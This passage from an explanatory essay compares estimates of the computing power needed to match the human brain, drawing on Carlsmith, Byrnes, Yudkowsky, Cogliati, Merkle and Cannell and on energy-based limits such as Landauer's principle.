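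Carlsmith bases his estimate of the firing rate mostly on the brain's energy supply. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and the experts he consulted tended to use averages of 1 to 10. But each impulse uses energy, and Lennie calculated in 2003 that cortical neurons average 0.16 impulses a second, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings may give higher averages because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, over 90% of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. If the true average were ten impulses a second, the top of the range would rise to 10^18 FLOP/s.

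The low figure for operations per event comes from the simplest model of a synapse, in which an arriving impulse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount. A program can do this with one addition, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. The high figure accounts for how the effect of an impulse builds up and fades. Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 operations for this, and Carlsmith raised that to 100 to cover things he might have missed. Two of his experts thought a model could summarise this time course with little computation or ignore it.

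The estimate spans four orders of magnitude. Two come from uncertainty about the number of FLOP per synaptic event, and the other two come from the number of synapses and the average firing rate combined. The FLOP per event is also the hardest term to measure, because a researcher would have to know which of a synapse's activities matter to the task. The midpoints of the three terms on a logarithmic scale are about 3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 impulses a second and 10 FLOP per event, which multiply to roughly 10^15 FLOP/s.

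Multiplying by synaptic events assumes that a synapse needs no computation between impulses, and this assumption could matter more than any term in the table. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps and one FLOP per update, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as one FLOP per event. Carlsmith regards the wasted computation as an engineering problem, and at least one large simulation, from 2009, avoided it by updating synapses only when impulses arrived.

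### The cost of one neuron

A model must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons, so this might seem a minor expense. But an average synapse receives an impulse only every one to ten seconds, while a program may have to update each neuron every millisecond. The two costs can therefore be similar, depending on the model:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
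|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network, updated every 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's two-equation model | about 10^4 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of ion flows, without dendrites | about 10^6 | about 10^17 |
| Deep network imitating a detailed cortical neuron | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for how ions crossing a cell's membrane produce an impulse, is more detailed than the task requires. He therefore uses 10^17 as his high figure for firing decisions too. Some of his evidence comes from a 2012 review by Naud and Gerstner, in which simpler models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable impulses in pyramidal cells, a common type of neuron in the cortex. However, the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body in a laboratory dish, so the results do not cover what happens in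 the dendrites.

A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives provides mixed evidence on whether simple neuron models are adequate. It produces the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles, and Hodgkin–Huxley-type models without dendrites reproduce those rhythms well. But Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biology also ensures smooth transitions between modes of operation, which most models cannot capture. Reproducing the rhythms therefore doesn't show that a simple model is enough.

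### What dendrites could add

Dendrites can do more than carry signals to the cell body. Inputs that arrive together on one branch can have a different effect from the same inputs spread over several, and branches can produce impulses of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, branches produced impulses five to ten times as often as the cell body did.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave Carlsmith a reason to expect the extra computation to be modest. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and applies a single 10-FLOP nonlinear step would use 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs were split among ten branches, each applying its own nonlinear step before passing on its result, the total would rise only to 1,120. Since a branching tree cannot have more junctions than inputs, even the most elaborate tree would raise the total only about elevenfold.

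This argument works if the program already processes every input at every time step. If it instead computes only when an impulse reaches a synapse, a neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one impulse a second, has only about one event per millisecond to process. Also updating 100 branches every millisecond could then increase the computation a hundredfold. Carlsmith notes that many models of dendrites use fewer branches, and that a program might not have to update them at every step.

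The main evidence for a much higher cost is a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues. They trained a neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and they needed seven layers with 128 channels each. Carlsmith works out the cost as follows:

- First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps
- Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million steps
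- Total: roughly 10 million steps per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, counting each step as two operations

When Beniaguev and colleagues removed NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate it. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the effects of those receptors.

Running the larger network for each of 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. This figure is weak evidence that the brain's work requires that much computing power. Beniaguev and colleagues described their network as an upper limit and expected that a smaller one might do. They also trained it to reproduce voltages and the timing of single impulses very precisely, and a task may not require that precision. And a system that takes a lot of computation to predict may not be doing that much computation itself.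 Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't perform a supercomputer's tasks.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test: teaching a living neuron a task that such a network can do, like recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

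### Learning and slower signals

A program that matched a person would also have to learn. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for this, which keeps the total between 10^13 and 10^17. Simple rules that strengthen a synapse according to the activity on either side of it take perhaps three to five operations per update. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, takes about twice as much computation per step as running the network. Some changes in the brain are also slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the small spines on dendrites appeared or disappeared over two weeks, so a program could use many operations on each such change without adding much to the total.

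The allowance is too small if the relevant variables change continually between impulses. A learning rule that ran at every synapse each millisecond would add 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s for each operation it performed. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane. The brain has considerably more ion channels than synapses. Carlsmith ranks learning among his largest uncertainties because there is no agreed model of how the brain learns.

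Chemical signals outside the synapses probably add less. Neuropeptides, for example, drift through the space between cells and affect whole groups of neurons, but it may take about 400 impulses to release a single packet of them. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, help regulate synapses and are about as numerous as neurons. If each glial cell took as much computation to model as a neuron, glia would at most about double the total, and by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron.

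Electrical junctions, which pass current directly between neurons, are harder to dismiss. They are rarer than chemical synapses, but a program may have to update them every millisecond instead of about once a second. In that case, they would have to be about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses to require no more computation in total. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as secondary, but he concedes that this view of less-studied signals may partly reflect old assumptions and limited instruments.

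### If finer detail matters

Some of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for brain emulation give an idea of the cost if these simplifications fail:

| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Impulses of individual neurons | 10^18 |
| Chemicals involved in metabolism | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

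Participants in an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation mostly expected the level of detail needed to lie between individual impulses and metabolism, a span of seven orders of magnitude in computing power. They were not a representative sample of neuroscientists. The figures are also rough. Carlsmith points out that Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^18 FLOP per second is inconsistent with their own method, since 10^15 parts, 10 FLOP per part and 1,000 steps a second would give 10^19.

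They aimed to copy a brain, not just to match what a person can do. Neurons are noisy and people still think reliably, so anyone who thinks that human-level performance needs the lower rows of the table has to explain why a task would depend on the exact state of a protein.

### Counting communication

It is easier to count the signals sent between neurons than to decide how much computing each one represents. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) uses a unit from a supercomputer benchmark, traversed edges per second. The benchmark measures how fast a machine can search a large random network by following the links, or edges, between its points. If neurons are the points and synapses the edges, each synaptic event is one traversal. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, gives the calculation:

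1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 impulses per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second

Sequoia, the fastest supercomputer on the benchmark at the time, scored 2.3 × 10^13, so Grace put the brain at between one and thirty times Sequoia's level. AI Impacts argues that communication may be the limiting factor for both brains and large computers, since both devote a large share of their resources to moving signals. If so, a machine with plenty of arithmetic speed could still fall short of the brain.

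The count uses the first two of Carlsmith's three terms, so it shares any error in the number of synapses or the firing rate. It avoids the third term, which is the most uncertain, but converting the result to FLOP/s removes that advantage. AI Impacts made this conversion using the ratio of traversed edges to FLOP/s in a few existing computers, and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The ratio implies about 600 FLOP per traversal, but that reflects how engineers balanced those machines and isn't evidence that a synapse needs 600.

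According to AI Impacts, the figure is a minimum for the communication needed by a simulation that includes every connection and impulse. A program that worked differently could need less. A simulation that fetched one byte from memory per synaptic event would need between 10 and 360 times the memory bandwidth of an RTX 5090.

### Enough, or the least that would do

Based on this evidence, Carlsmith thinks that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the human brain's performance and that more than 10^21 is unlikely to be needed. His median for the type of brain model he considers most relevant is also about 10^15, which is about ten times the 32-bit peak of an RTX 5090 and a little over half its 4-bit peak. Carlsmith, a philosopher, formed these judgements after consulting more than 30 experts, and he warns that his way of finding experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

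As with the brick bridge, counting the brain's parts can show that a given amount of computing power is enough, but not the minimum needed. The estimate can be far too high when nobody knows what the parts do. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, a graphics processor with about 2 × 10^10 transistors that runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle, or 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times less. Neurons are not transistors, so the example doesn't provide a correction factor for the brain, but it shows how large the savings factor could be. Carlsmith finds the reasons to go below his range more persuasive than the reasons to go above it.

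The estimate could also be too low. No one has built a model of a whole brain that performs human tasks, so even 10^17 FLOP/s is enough only if the underlying model includes everything that matters, and the lower figures depend more heavily on that condition. At 10^17, there is enough computation for a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, or for 100 operations per event at the highest event rate. A figure of 10^13 is enough only if one addition captures a synapse, something like a simple artificial unit captures a neuron, and synapse counts and firing rates are low. A cautious estimate that allows for how poorly the brain is understood would therefore be at the top of the range or higher, since the middle figure of 10^15 already assumes that much of the biology can be left out.

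## The case that an ordinary PC is enough

Human-equivalent computing power could be far below Carlsmith's middle figure of 10^15 FLOP/s if a program can get the brain's results without copying its parts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the boldest claims of this kind. In late 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how much more existing hardware could do with better algorithms. In the transcript of their conversation (Ngo and Yudkowsky), he answered that a superintelligence could probably run human-level thinking at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with poorer fine motor control. He also wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995, though getting close might take them a hundred years or a thousand.

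Minsky held that the computers of his day were adequate, which Hall took to mean a top-end PC of 2007. Byrnes specifies the most powerful machine of the three, a 2023 gaming PC with Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, and gives a 75% probability that it is enough. The table gives the savings factor that each claim requires, starting from Moravec's estimate or from Carlsmith's. The factors for the 286 are based on an assumed 12.5 MHz chip that takes about seven clock cycles per instruction.

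| Claim | Machine | Operations per second | Savings factor from 10^14 (Moravec) | Savings factor from 10^15 (Carlsmith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, superintelligent programmer | 286 chip | 2 × 10^6 | 50 million | 500 million |
| Yudkowsky, human programmers | Home computer, 1995 | 3 × 10^7 | 3 million | 30 million |
| Minsky, as dated by Hall | Top-end PC, 2007 | 10^11 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
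| Byrnes | RTX 4090 | 8.3 × 10^13 | 1.2 | 12 |

### Yudkowsky's reasons

Byrnes knew of no written justification for Yudkowsky's two figures. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had specific ideas about how to build AGI, and that they made him expect its computing needs to differ greatly from the brain's. He didn't want to explain the ideas because he thought publishing them would be dangerous if they were right and would prove nothing if they were wrong.

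He argued instead against using the brain as a guide at all. People and AI systems both consume energy, but in such different ways that nobody would estimate one's consumption from the other's. He expected the same to be true of computation, and thought anyone who learned how the first AGI worked would lose confidence in biological comparisons. Ngo replied that learning more had sometimes moved him the other way. He had once been persuaded that AI would advance suddenly because humans had. Then he looked into human evolution and concluded that the sudden human advance was partly due to a cultural shift that AI training would not repeat.

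Even if Yudkowsky is right about biological comparisons, that doesn't favor a low figure, because an unreliable estimate can be wrong in either direction. His other remark to Ngo supports low figures more directly. He said making a fixed algorithm more efficient often gains little compared with switching to a different algorithm. Ngo had just cited OpenAI's finding of a 44-fold efficiency gain in seven years. At that pace, programmers could reduce the hardware needed from an RTX 4090 to a 1995 home computer in about 27 years, well within the century or more that Yudkowsky allowed. But the total gain would have to be nearly three-million-fold, and he gave no reason to think that general intelligence can be made that much more efficient.

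The closest thing to an argument that an ordinary PC is enough is a passage by Yudkowsky that Jacob Cannell quotes, and disputes, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after each impulse, and Yudkowsky estimated that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. He expected the brain's "software" for general intelligence to fall short of the maximum as well, because evolution has had much less time to improve it than to improve neurons.

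The factor of half a million measures energy efficiency, so it can't be used to reduce the estimate of how many operations are needed. Even if the brain wasted operations on the same scale, dividing Moravec's 10^14 by 500,000 would leave 2 × 10^8 operations per second. That is about seven times the speed of a 1995 home computer and a hundred times that of a 286.

### Live video on a 286

Byrnes finds one objection to the 286 claim plausible. A program that handles live video has to perform at least a few operations on every pixel of every image, which would be more than the chip could do in time. A 12.5 MHz chip runs 12.5 million clock cycles a second. Adding a number from memory takes about seven cycles, and multiplying two small numbers takes about thirteen.

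- At the retina's resolution, a million points ten times a second, the chip has 1.25 cycles per point, too few for a single addition.
- At 320 × 240 pixels, it has about 16 cycles per pixel, enough for two additions.
- A simple filter that combines each pixel with its eight neighbours takes nine multiplications and nine additions, or 180 cycles. Applying it to one 320 × 240 image takes 1.1 seconds.

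The objection is therefore correct for any program that processes whole images at a useful resolution. However, a program could examine only one pixel in sixteen. That leaves 4,800 pixels per image and about 260 cycles for each, so the chip could run the filter ten times a second with 30% of its time left. Once the program had found an object, it could search only the surrounding area in the next image. Human eyes similarly see fine detail only near the centre of view.

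Such shortcuts achieved modest results in practice. In Moravec's experience, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line or spot on a mottled background, 10 MIPS to follow a complex grey patch, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. A 286 runs at roughly 2 MIPS and a 1995 home computer at 30, so neither could have followed a road with the methods of the 1990s.

None of this rules out a program that works only with text. To write Carlsmith's referee report, for example, a program has to read a paper, which involves far less data per second than watching video. Byrnes's second objection also applies to text. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes of memory. His hunch is that this can't hold enough knowledge for human-level work, and that the chip is too slow to rederive whatever it can't store.

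### Minsky's claim

In his article for the Foresight Institute, Hall doesn't give Minsky's reasons for the claim, so readers have only Minsky's experience to go on. Hall also describes how experience could mislead people in this field. Early researchers had computers that easily solved differential equations, so they could hardly have imagined that the same machines lacked the power to play with children's blocks.

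Hall also says slow computers led researchers to favour algorithms that ran quickly on a single processor. If he is right, researchers may have passed over better methods because the first versions would have been too slow to try. Their failure to build AI on those machines would then be only weak evidence against Minsky's claim, since the best possible code might still have run on them.

### Byrnes's computing argument

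In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes derives his estimate from the brain. His standard is an AGI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives an 85% probability that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run such an AGI at a fifth of human speed or faster. He sets aside whether a 286 would be enough because the answer makes no difference to policy. If a gaming PC is enough, the hardware for AGI is already in too many homes for governments to control.

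Byrnes's first premise is that the brain's own computing power is an upper limit on what an AGI needs. Some people doubt that programmers could match the brain's efficiency, because evolution has filled it with finely tuned machinery, but he thinks a small team could find the important settings by trial and error. He is also unconvinced that the brain's basic design is wasteful. When he reads proposals for better designs, he usually concludes that the brain already works that way or does something better. Leaving out functions an AGI doesn't need, such as smell, might halve the computing power required.

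He expects hardware to make a larger difference. He thinks the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, exists mainly to compensate for neurons' slow signals, so a chip with fast signals would not need one.

The second premise is that the brain has 10^13 to 10^14 synaptic events a second, compared with Carlsmith's 10^13 to 10^15. Byrnes prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15. He traces the higher count to two sources. One is an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and the other is a calculation that rounded several numbers up and treated every neuron as having as many synapses as a large cortical cell. He also thinks 0.1 impulses a second is a better average firing rate than 1, because the neurons that fire fastest are small and have few synapses.

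Third, he allows at most one FLOP per synaptic event, the bottom of Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100. He cites a model of the cortex's pyramidal cells in which synapses and dendrites do little more than logical ANDs and ORs, each of which would take a computer much less than one FLOP. He strongly suspects that real synapses do other things too, so he treats the model as suggestive. It can't rule out the higher figures, because nobody has shown that it covers everything these cells contribute to thinking.

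The fourth premise is that implementing the brain's learning algorithm directly takes perhaps 100 times less computation than simulating the neurons that run it. Byrnes compares this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The processor can multiply them itself in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip, tracking how thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors change from moment to moment. The simulation is orders of magnitude slower because nearly all the work goes into reproducing the calculator's parts. Simulating neurons might waste computation in the same way, but the analogy doesn't establish how much, and Byrnes writes of the factor of 100, "I'm stating this without justification".

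Taken together, the premises give:

10^13 to 10^14 events per second × 1 FLOP ÷ 100 = 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s

The lower end is Minsky's level on Hall's scale, but Byrnes doesn't claim a figure this low. He calls 10^14 FLOP/s, which is close to the RTX 4090's peak, a very conservative upper limit and keeps the factor of 100 as a safety margin. His conclusion can therefore hold even if one of his premises is wrong. If a synaptic event takes 100 FLOP, the requirement is still at most 10^14 FLOP/s as long as direct code saves a factor of 100. Without that saving, it could reach 10^16 FLOP/s, about 120 times the card's peak.

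The third and fourth premises also overlap. A model that uses one FLOP per synaptic event already omits nearly all of the synapse's biology, so it is far from a transistor-by-transistor simulation. Code that was another 100 times more efficient would have to do the work of 100 synaptic events with one operation. That may be possible if groups of neurons do something simple together, as Moravec supposed, but the calculator analogy is not evidence for it.

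Byrnes added a measured example in December 2025. The Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990, ran at about 3 MHz. One programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly struggled to run his emulator at full speed on a 3,000 MHz PC, although less faithful emulators had played the same games on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s. Judged by clock speed, dropping the unnecessary detail reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 120, which is close to Byrnes's guess. But even the less faithful emulators needed a clock about eight times as fast as the console's. The example shows that a faithful copy can be wasteful, but it gives no reason to think that a program can do the job with fewer operations than the original.

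Byrnes also compares the brain with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. He supposes that running the model once and updating it takes 3 × 10^11 operations and achieves about as much as a 0.3-second thought. If the cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s and a tenth of it does comparable work, a thought takes 3 × 10^12 operations, ten times as many as GPT-3 uses.

His count for GPT-3 is probably too low. A model with 175 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter to process a word fragment and four more to learn from it, or about 10^12 in total. This reduces GPT-3's advantage to a factor of three. The comparison also depends on treating one word fragment as a thought, but it still suggests that silicon isn't much less efficient per operation than the brain.

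Other forecasters expected AGI to need far more computing power. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that an AI that matched humans would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. He considered this at least 3,000 times too high. He guessed that they were assuming no important new algorithms, but he also noted that their test for matching humans was much easier than his. A very large language model might pass it by brute force. Their figure could then be right for that model, even if a better design needed much less.

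### Chess and the bee

In a 2018 remark that Byrnes quotes, Christiano gave a different reason to expect large savings in computing power. He said that playing chess much better than any human takes "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain". Chess turned out to be easy for a program designed to play it, although people once thought it demanded all of a person's intelligence. Christiano thought that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but he didn't know how much better. He found it conceivable that an AI as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outperform people at both.

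Byrnes couldn't find Christiano's calculation, so he tried to reconstruct it. He guessed that a network like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, needs fewer than 50 million parameters to play superhuman chess. A honeybee has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses, so it has at least twenty times as many synapses as the network has parameters.

Comparing the two networks by computing speed instead of size gives a different result. A network of this kind reuses most of its parameters at each of the board's 64 squares, so with 50 million parameters it needs about 6 × 10^9 operations to evaluate one position. At Carlsmith's average rates for the human brain, a bee's synapses would receive 10^8 to 10^9 impulses a second. At one FLOP per impulse, the bee's brain would take between six seconds and a minute to do as much computation as the network does for one position. At 100 FLOP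 per impulse, it would do enough computation to evaluate between two and seventeen positions a second.

Christiano may have had in mind a chess program that needs less computing power. His broader point doesn't depend on the bee, because a computer can clearly beat people at chess with much less computing power than a human brain has. It is less clear how far this applies to work that people do better than machines. Chess has fixed rules and a small board, so it is the kind of task where a purpose-built program should save the most computing power.

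### Cogliati's search for a lower limit

Josh Cogliati approached the question from below in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*. He wanted to know which computers could safely run any program at all, even one from an unknown and possibly hostile source, and he classified machines by how likely they were to be able to run a dangerous AGI:

| Machine | Memory | FLOP/s | Cogliati's judgement |
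|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 KiB | 2.5 × 10^4 | Almost certainly safe |
| Cray-1 supercomputer, 1975 | 8 MiB | 1.6 × 10^8 | Probably safe from accidental AGI |
| Raspberry Pi 4B, a small hobby computer | 4 GiB | 1.35 × 10^10 | Unknown |
| IBM's Watson, 2011 | 16 TiB | 8 × 10^13 | Probably dangerous |
| Top-ten supercomputer, 2023 | 1,000 TiB | 6 × 10^16 | Almost certainly dangerous |

He reasoned that an AGI would need either fluent language to manipulate people or a good enough simulation of its surroundings to manipulate them. A Commodore 64 can't hold the vocabulary for fluent language. For the simulation, he considered a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 molecules, each described by nine four-byte numbers. Storing the cube's state at the beginning and end of a simulation takes 72,000 bytes, more than the machine's 65,536. He expected that someone could extend the proof about language to 512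 KiB. Modern language programs represent each word as a list of at least 100 numbers, so even at one byte per number, only about 5,000 words would fit.

Both arguments are based on memory, so they don't establish a minimum speed. The Cray-1 provides weaker evidence about speed. Programmers have had that much computing power for decades, and on their desks since the late 1990s, without creating AGI. Cogliati also compares the Cray-1 with a fruit fly, whose brain has about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and notes that evolution has not produced general intelligence in a brain that size.

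The Cray-1 is about five times as fast as Moravec's 1995 home computer. If the Cray-1 can't run an AGI, Yudkowsky's figures are too low. But Cogliati only judged the Cray-1 safe from people who might create an AGI by accident, without understanding what they were doing. That judgment doesn't cover a program that took a thousand years to perfect. Flies also never faced evolutionary pressure to think like people.

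Cogliati suspected that LaMDA, a Google chatbot, was already close to AGI, and calculated that Watson could have trained it in under a year. Watson is about as fast as an RTX 4090, so he and Byrnes nearly agree on speed. He saw the card's memory as the tighter constraint, since LaMDA's parameters, at four bytes each, would need 23 cards. He set his top category at three times Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10^16 for the brain, assuming that better algorithms would make the extra power superhuman.

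His safest and most dangerous machines differ in speed by a factor of 2.4 trillion, and he didn't know how to narrow that range. One experiment he proposed was to find the slowest, smallest computer that can play chess or Go at an expert level. In comments posted as jrincayc, he said he was fairly certain that hardware capable of AGI existed by 2010 and that it was possible such hardware existed around 1985, but he gave no calculation for either date.

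### How Byrnes could be wrong

Byrnes listed the most plausible ways his estimate could be too low by a factor of 1,000 or more, roughly from most to least likely:

- Researchers miss a principle that makes the brain far more efficient, make up for it with sheer computing power, and still haven't found it a few years after building AGI.
- Something that he, or everyone, has failed to think of raises the requirement.
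- His argument that the brain stores little information is confused, and an AGI needs 10 to 100 terabytes of memory.
- Researchers build AGI with a needlessly complicated algorithm and don't notice that a small part of it does all the work. He considers this unlikely, because someone would probably find the essential part within three years.

The first and last of these are about what programmers will discover. If either happened, the AGIs people actually built would need more than a gaming PC, but a better program that fitted on one could still exist. Only the other two are reasons to think the PC itself is inadequate.

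Byrnes lowered his probabilities slightly in response to Cannell's criticism of a draft. In June 2024, Byrnes conceded two mistakes about memory but kept his probabilities at 75% and 85% because he had already allowed for errors of that size. Unknown factors were still his main reason for not going higher.

### Training on the same PC

Byrnes found that learning takes far more computation, relative to a year of work, in language models than in people. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much of the brain's computing as a year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cites Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who estimated the same ratio at "several hundred million." Byrnes thinks Karnofsky extrapolated this figure from language models. The two ratios differ by about seven orders of magnitude.

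Byrnes has no firm explanation. In June 2023 he added a suggestion from the researcher Carl Shulman that a brain of human size would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans died of other causes long before then. Byrnes thinks this is at most part of the answer. He doubts that the brain's memory is large enough to benefit from so much learning, and expects the cortex to follow different learning rules from language models.

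If an AGI learned as a person does, training it would take about 20 years on one PC running at human speed, or about a week on 1,000 PCs if they could divide the work perfectly. Under Karnofsky's ratio, training would take several hundred million PC-years. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes strongly favored the smaller figure and guessed that something like one consumer gaming card could both train a human-level AGI from scratch and run it. He expected the training to take a thousandth of the computation that developers were using to train language models in 2022.

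That guess assumes a kind of AI that nobody has built. Byrnes believes that language models will never become AGI and that researchers will have to discover a learning algorithm more like the cortex's. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the cortex itself, which he describes as a fairly uniform structure of about 100 million repeating units that learns everything from vision to science. He refers readers to his 2023 essay for the computing power the algorithm would need, so the later guess adds no independent support for that essay's estimate.

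## The case that the brain leaves little to save

Byrnes expects a good program to do the brain's work with about a hundredth of the operations needed to simulate its neurons. Some researchers doubt that the brain wastes anywhere near that much, and much of their evidence concerns energy. The brain has a fixed power supply, and dividing it by the energy each signal uses gives the number of signals the brain can send per second.

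### Merkle's energy budget

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) took 25 watts for the whole brain and rounded it down to 10 because much of the energy does not go into useful computation. Later figures suggest that 10 watts was about right or slightly high. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) derives 9.6 watts from the brain's glucose use. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) subtracts the energy lost as heat and gets 6.2 watts in the form of ATP, the molecule that fuels cells.

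For the cost of a signal, Merkle used nerve fibres with an insulating sheath. The sheath has gaps about a millimetre apart, called nodes of Ranvier, and an impulse jumps from one to the next. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane, which the cell has to recharge. Merkle treated that stretch as a capacitor:

- Capacitance: 3 × 10^-13 farads for the gap and 6 × 10^-13 for the insulated part, or 9 × 10^-13 in all
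- Energy per jump at 0.11 volts: ½ × 0.11² × 9 × 10^-13 = 5 × 10^-15 joules
- Jumps per second: 10 watts ÷ 5 × 10^-15 joules = 2 × 10^15

Merkle then needed to know how many synapses a signal passes per millimetre. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses in a row, and the signal travels roughly 100 millimetres in that time. One synapse per millimetre gives 2 × 10^15 synaptic events a second. He considered this an upper bound, since thicker fibres and those without a sheath use more energy. He combined this figure with an estimate of 10^12 to 10^14 based on the retina and a third based on the number of synapses and their firing rates, and concluded that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations a second.

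The spacing of synapses is the weak step. Merkle followed one signal along a chain, but a nerve fibre branches, and each impulse reaches synapses on all the branches. Cannell's figures imply about 10^9 metres of wiring for 2 × 10^14 synapses, or one every five micrometres. With that spacing, Merkle's method would allow 200 times as many events. But he also left out the energy used at the synapse itself. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) gives a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that includes it:

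- Impulses: 10^11 neurons × 1 per second × 10^-10 joules = 10 watts
- Synaptic events: 10^15 synapses × 1 per second × 10^-14 joules = 10 watts

The total matches the brain's 20 watts at 10^15 synaptic events a second, half Merkle's figure, so his two omissions roughly cancel out. At Meier's energy per event, Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 calculations a second would take 200 watts if each were a separate signal. The brain's energy use is therefore good evidence against the highest counts of signals, but it doesn't show how many operations a computer needs to replace each one.

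### Landauer's principle and Carlsmith's ceiling

Merkle's limit applies to nerve fibres. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer described one that applies to any machine that erases information. Erasing a bit forces two possible states into one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible microscopic states to fall, so the surroundings must gain some, which means that the machine gives off heat. The least energy it can lose per bit is:

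E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature the minimum is 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

Carlsmith turned this into a ceiling on human-equivalent computing power by assuming that matching the brain takes at most one FLOP for each bit it erases, which gives 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Landauer's principle does not guarantee this assumption, because it sets no minimum energy for a process that erases nothing. The assumption is still generous, since a FLOP does much more than erase a bit. Under this ceiling, human-level performance does not require the most detailed emulations in Sandberg and Bostrom's list, such as the one that tracks metabolism at 10^25 FLOP/s. But the ceiling is seven million times Carlsmith's middle figure, and it sets no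 lower limit on the computing power a program needs.

Estimates of how close the brain comes to Landauer's minimum depend on how much computation they assume it does. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second on 128 bits each. That would require at least 2.37 watts, and the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, so it would be using only 1.26 times the minimum. If the brain instead performs 10^15 such operations a second, it would be using about 8,000 times the minimum.

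### Cannell's argument

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the bare Landauer figure is useless as a practical standard, because at that energy a bit is wrong half the time. A reliable machine needs between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt per bit, roughly 5 to 50 times as much. He applies this requirement to the brain's two main tasks, carrying signals and combining them.

He treats a wire as a chain of elements about a nanometre long, each using that energy for every bit that passes. This comes to between 10 and 100 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per bit per millimetre, close to what the wires on real chips use. At 10 bits a second, the brain's wiring would need 0.1 to 1 watt.

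To estimate the energy needed to combine signals, Cannell assumes that a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength, about as precisely as a computer using 8-bit numbers. An analogue device represents quantities by amounts of charge, and needs about 100,000 charged particles to keep random noise low enough for that precision. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, each multiplication uses about 1.6 × 10^-15 joules, so 10^14 to 10^15 of them a second would use 0.16 to 1.6 watts. The brain runs on about 10 usable watts, so Cannell concludes that it is within roughly a factor of ten of the practical limit for a machine of its size.

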